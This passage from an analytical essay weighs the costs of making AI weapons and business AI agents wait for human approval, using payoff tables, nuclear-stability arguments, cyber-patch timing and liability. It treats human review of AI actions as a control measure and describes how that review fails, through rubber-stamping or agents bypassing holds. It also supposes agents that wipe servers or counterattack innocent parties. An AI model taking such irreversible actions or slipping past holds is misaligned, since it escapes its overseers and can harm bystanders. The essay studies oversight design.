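Viteznik concedes that the five-second rule would be a disadvantage if China or Russia used weapons that fire at machine speed, but replies that US forces already cope with late data and broken communications, and that fast systems such as the navy's Aegis still leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene.

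This is a reasonable answer for a single shot, but the waits add up if one operator has to consider many targets in turn. Forty attack boats at five seconds each would take 200 seconds. The operator could approve them as a group, but would then have little time to think about each one.

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that human review can slow a weapon down without catching its errors. It cites reports that Israeli officers using the targeting system Lavender were under pressure to approve targets faster than they could check them.

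Whether a country would choose to wait without an agreement depends on how much its own errors hurt it and how much speed helps. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether their weapons should wait. A country that doesn't wait makes errors that cost it 5 points, for example by shooting down its own aircraft. Being faster than the other gains it 3 points and costs the slower country 3. If both are equally fast, neither gains. A's result comes first:

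| | B waits | B does not wait |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −3, −2 |
| **A does not wait** | −2, −3 | −5, −5 |

A does better by waiting, whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 0 instead of −2, and if B doesn't, A gets −3 instead of −5. The same is true for B, so both wait even without an agreement.

Now suppose that being faster is worth 8 points instead of 3:

| | B waits | B does not wait |
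|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −8, 3 |
| **A does not wait** | 3, −8 | −5, −5 |

Now A and B each do better by not waiting, whatever the other does. Both end up with −5, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to wait would need penalties as well as inspections, because each country would gain by cheating even if it knew that the other was complying.

In a middle case, being slower costs 8 points but being faster gains only 3. If B waits, A gets 0 by waiting and −2 by not waiting. If B doesn't wait, A gets −8 by waiting and −5 by not waiting. Each country therefore wants to wait only if it expects the other to. The feared re-alerting race between nuclear powers has much the same structure. In such a case, reliable inspections might be enough, because neither side wants to cheat once it is confident that the other is waiting.

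The points count only the harm each country suffers itself. If a weapon's errors mostly kill civilians elsewhere, they may do very little harm to the country responsible, and it may choose speed even when the total harm is far greater than its own gain.

### How confidence reduces the need for speed

Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a country is less likely to automate in dangerous ways if it trusts its second-strike forces to survive an attack. Such a country loses less by being slow. In the middle case, reducing that loss from 8 points to 3 would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did.

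Horowitz writes that senior US officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in core nuclear roles, while Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. North Korea and Pakistan may also find automation more tempting because they feel more vulnerable. This pattern fits the theory, but other differences between the countries could also explain it. Horowitz also suggests that authoritarian governments may like automation because they distrust their own officers. He leaves the role of second-strike confidence as a question for future evidence to settle.

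AI could also make governments less confident that waiting is safe. Drones and image recognition might track missiles on trucks, and sensor networks might detect submarines. Horowitz doubts that either would soon make a disarming attack reliable, since trucks can move before a weapon arrives and underwater communication is difficult. But a government that feared such an attack might rush to automate even if the attack would have failed.

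AI could also give leaders more time to decide how to respond to a missile launch by recognising it sooner. A country could therefore automate detection while keeping a delay before any launch of its own. But nobody has data from real nuclear attacks to train such a system, so developers would have to rely on simulations, and the system might raise new kinds of false alarm.

Horowitz's argument is about nuclear forces, but it probably applies to other weapons. A fleet that can keep fighting after losing a ship has less need to fire within seconds than one that the first hit would cripple.

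### When a late repair is the catastrophe

In cyber defence, a delay meant to prevent harm can cause it. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker that measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it. That average fell to a year in about 2021, a month in 2025 and less than a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will reach one minute by 2028.

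AI tools can now write a fix for a security flaw and send it to a person for review. If attackers need only minutes to exploit the flaw, they may break in while the fix waits for approval. But the average time to the first known attack overstates the danger to most organisations, because that attack usually hits someone else.

Suppose a company takes eight hours to review each repair. One repair in ten has a fault that would cause a $100,000 outage, and the review catches all of them, so it saves $10,000 per repair on average. A break-in would cost $200,000. If attacks on the company arrive at random, the expected loss from waiting depends on how soon they tend to come:

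| Average time until an attack on the company | Chance of an attack during the review | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1% | $2,200 |
| 1 week | 5% | $9,300 |
| 1 day | 28% | $57,000 |
| 1 hour | Almost 100% | $200,000 |

Reviewing first is clearly worthwhile when attacks take a month to arrive, and only just worthwhile when they take a week. When they take a day, reviewing first loses almost six times as much as it saves.

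The company can install the repair at once, keep the old version, and review the repair afterwards, which is better than either waiting or skipping the review. This replaces the required delay with a period in which the company can undo the repair. It suits repairs because the company can usually remove a bad one, but nobody can make stolen data secret again. If even a short outage would be dangerous, as in a hospital, the company could first install the repair on a few machines.

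Compound did not have this option, because its week-long process also applied to repairs.

Some defensive actions should still wait. An agent that wipes a server to remove an intruder may destroy the only copy of the company's data, and one that attacks the apparent source of a break-in may harm an innocent company whose computers the intruder has taken over. Disconnecting the server is usually a better first step, because the company can reconnect it later.

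Attackers can also exploit a fast route, as they did at Beanstalk, so this one should accept repairs only from sources the company has approved in advance.

### What waiting costs a company

Companies that use AI agents also have to weigh errors against speed. Anthropic reports a 25% increase in code changes for business users of auto mode, which lets a model approve most actions. That gives a rough idea of how much approval prompts slow work down, but teams that choose auto mode may already work faster than others, and more code changes don't necessarily mean more useful software.

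Reviews also take up people's attention. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took a median of 33 seconds per request with the display that led to the fewest unsafe approvals. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 actions a day would take more than nine hours. If 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, as Anthropic estimates for its public API, reviewing those eight would take less than five minutes.

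Delaying only irreversible actions therefore slows an agent far less than delaying everything it does. A company could check that the system identifies those actions correctly by having people also review a small random sample of the actions it doesn't delay.

How much a hold delays an agent also depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. A one-hour hold on each of eight payments barely slows an agent that has other work to do. The same holds add eight hours if each step needs the previous payment to finish. An agent that prepares everything first and makes all its payments at the end might need only one hour-long hold.

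Two suppliers might use agents to answer requests for quotes. Most buyers accept the first reasonable offer, so an hour's delay can lose a customer, but offers are binding, so a wrong price can be expensive. If errors lose each supplier 5 points and speed is worth 3, as in the first payoff table, both suppliers let someone check their offers, but neither does if speed is worth 8.

Liability can change this choice. Suppose speed is worth 3 points, but suppliers' contracts pass most of the cost of errors on to customers, leaving the supplier to bear only 1 point. A supplier that skips the check gains 2 points if its rival waits, and loses 1 point instead of 3 if its rival skips it too, so both skip it. Making suppliers pay for the full harm would raise their cost of errors back to 5 points and make waiting worthwhile again.

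Insurance could encourage or discourage delay. A policy that pays for agents' errors regardless of precautions makes errors cheaper for the company, so it has less reason to wait. An insurer that charges less for companies with a tested hold gives them a reason to keep it, but the insurer would need to check that agents can't bypass the hold and that someone uses the time to review their decisions.

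A rule that applies to every supplier would remove the advantage of skipping the wait. Such a rule is easier to arrange between companies than between armies, because a government can inspect and fine companies in its own market. ARI's five-second rule would bind every company that sells weapons to the US military, but not the makers of Chinese or Russian weapons. A common rule would still burden some companies more than others, since an hour's delay matters more to a company that sells urgent repairs than to one that sells furniture.

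Companies can also comply with a rule without getting any real review. The Cipher Brief describes an arrangement at Microsoft that the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2025. The Pentagon restricted foreigners' access to sensitive systems, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter changes written by engineers in China. The escorts often lacked the skill to understand the changes and approved them anyway, so Microsoft was paying for an extra step that added little protection.

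Liability can fail in a similar way if it falls on the wrong person. A company that can blame the employee who clicked "approve" has little reason to give that employee more time or better information. The Cipher Brief's piece argues that when people can't meaningfully check a machine's decisions, those who built the system and authorised its use should bear more of the responsibility. They are also the ones who can lengthen the delay or improve what the reviewer sees.
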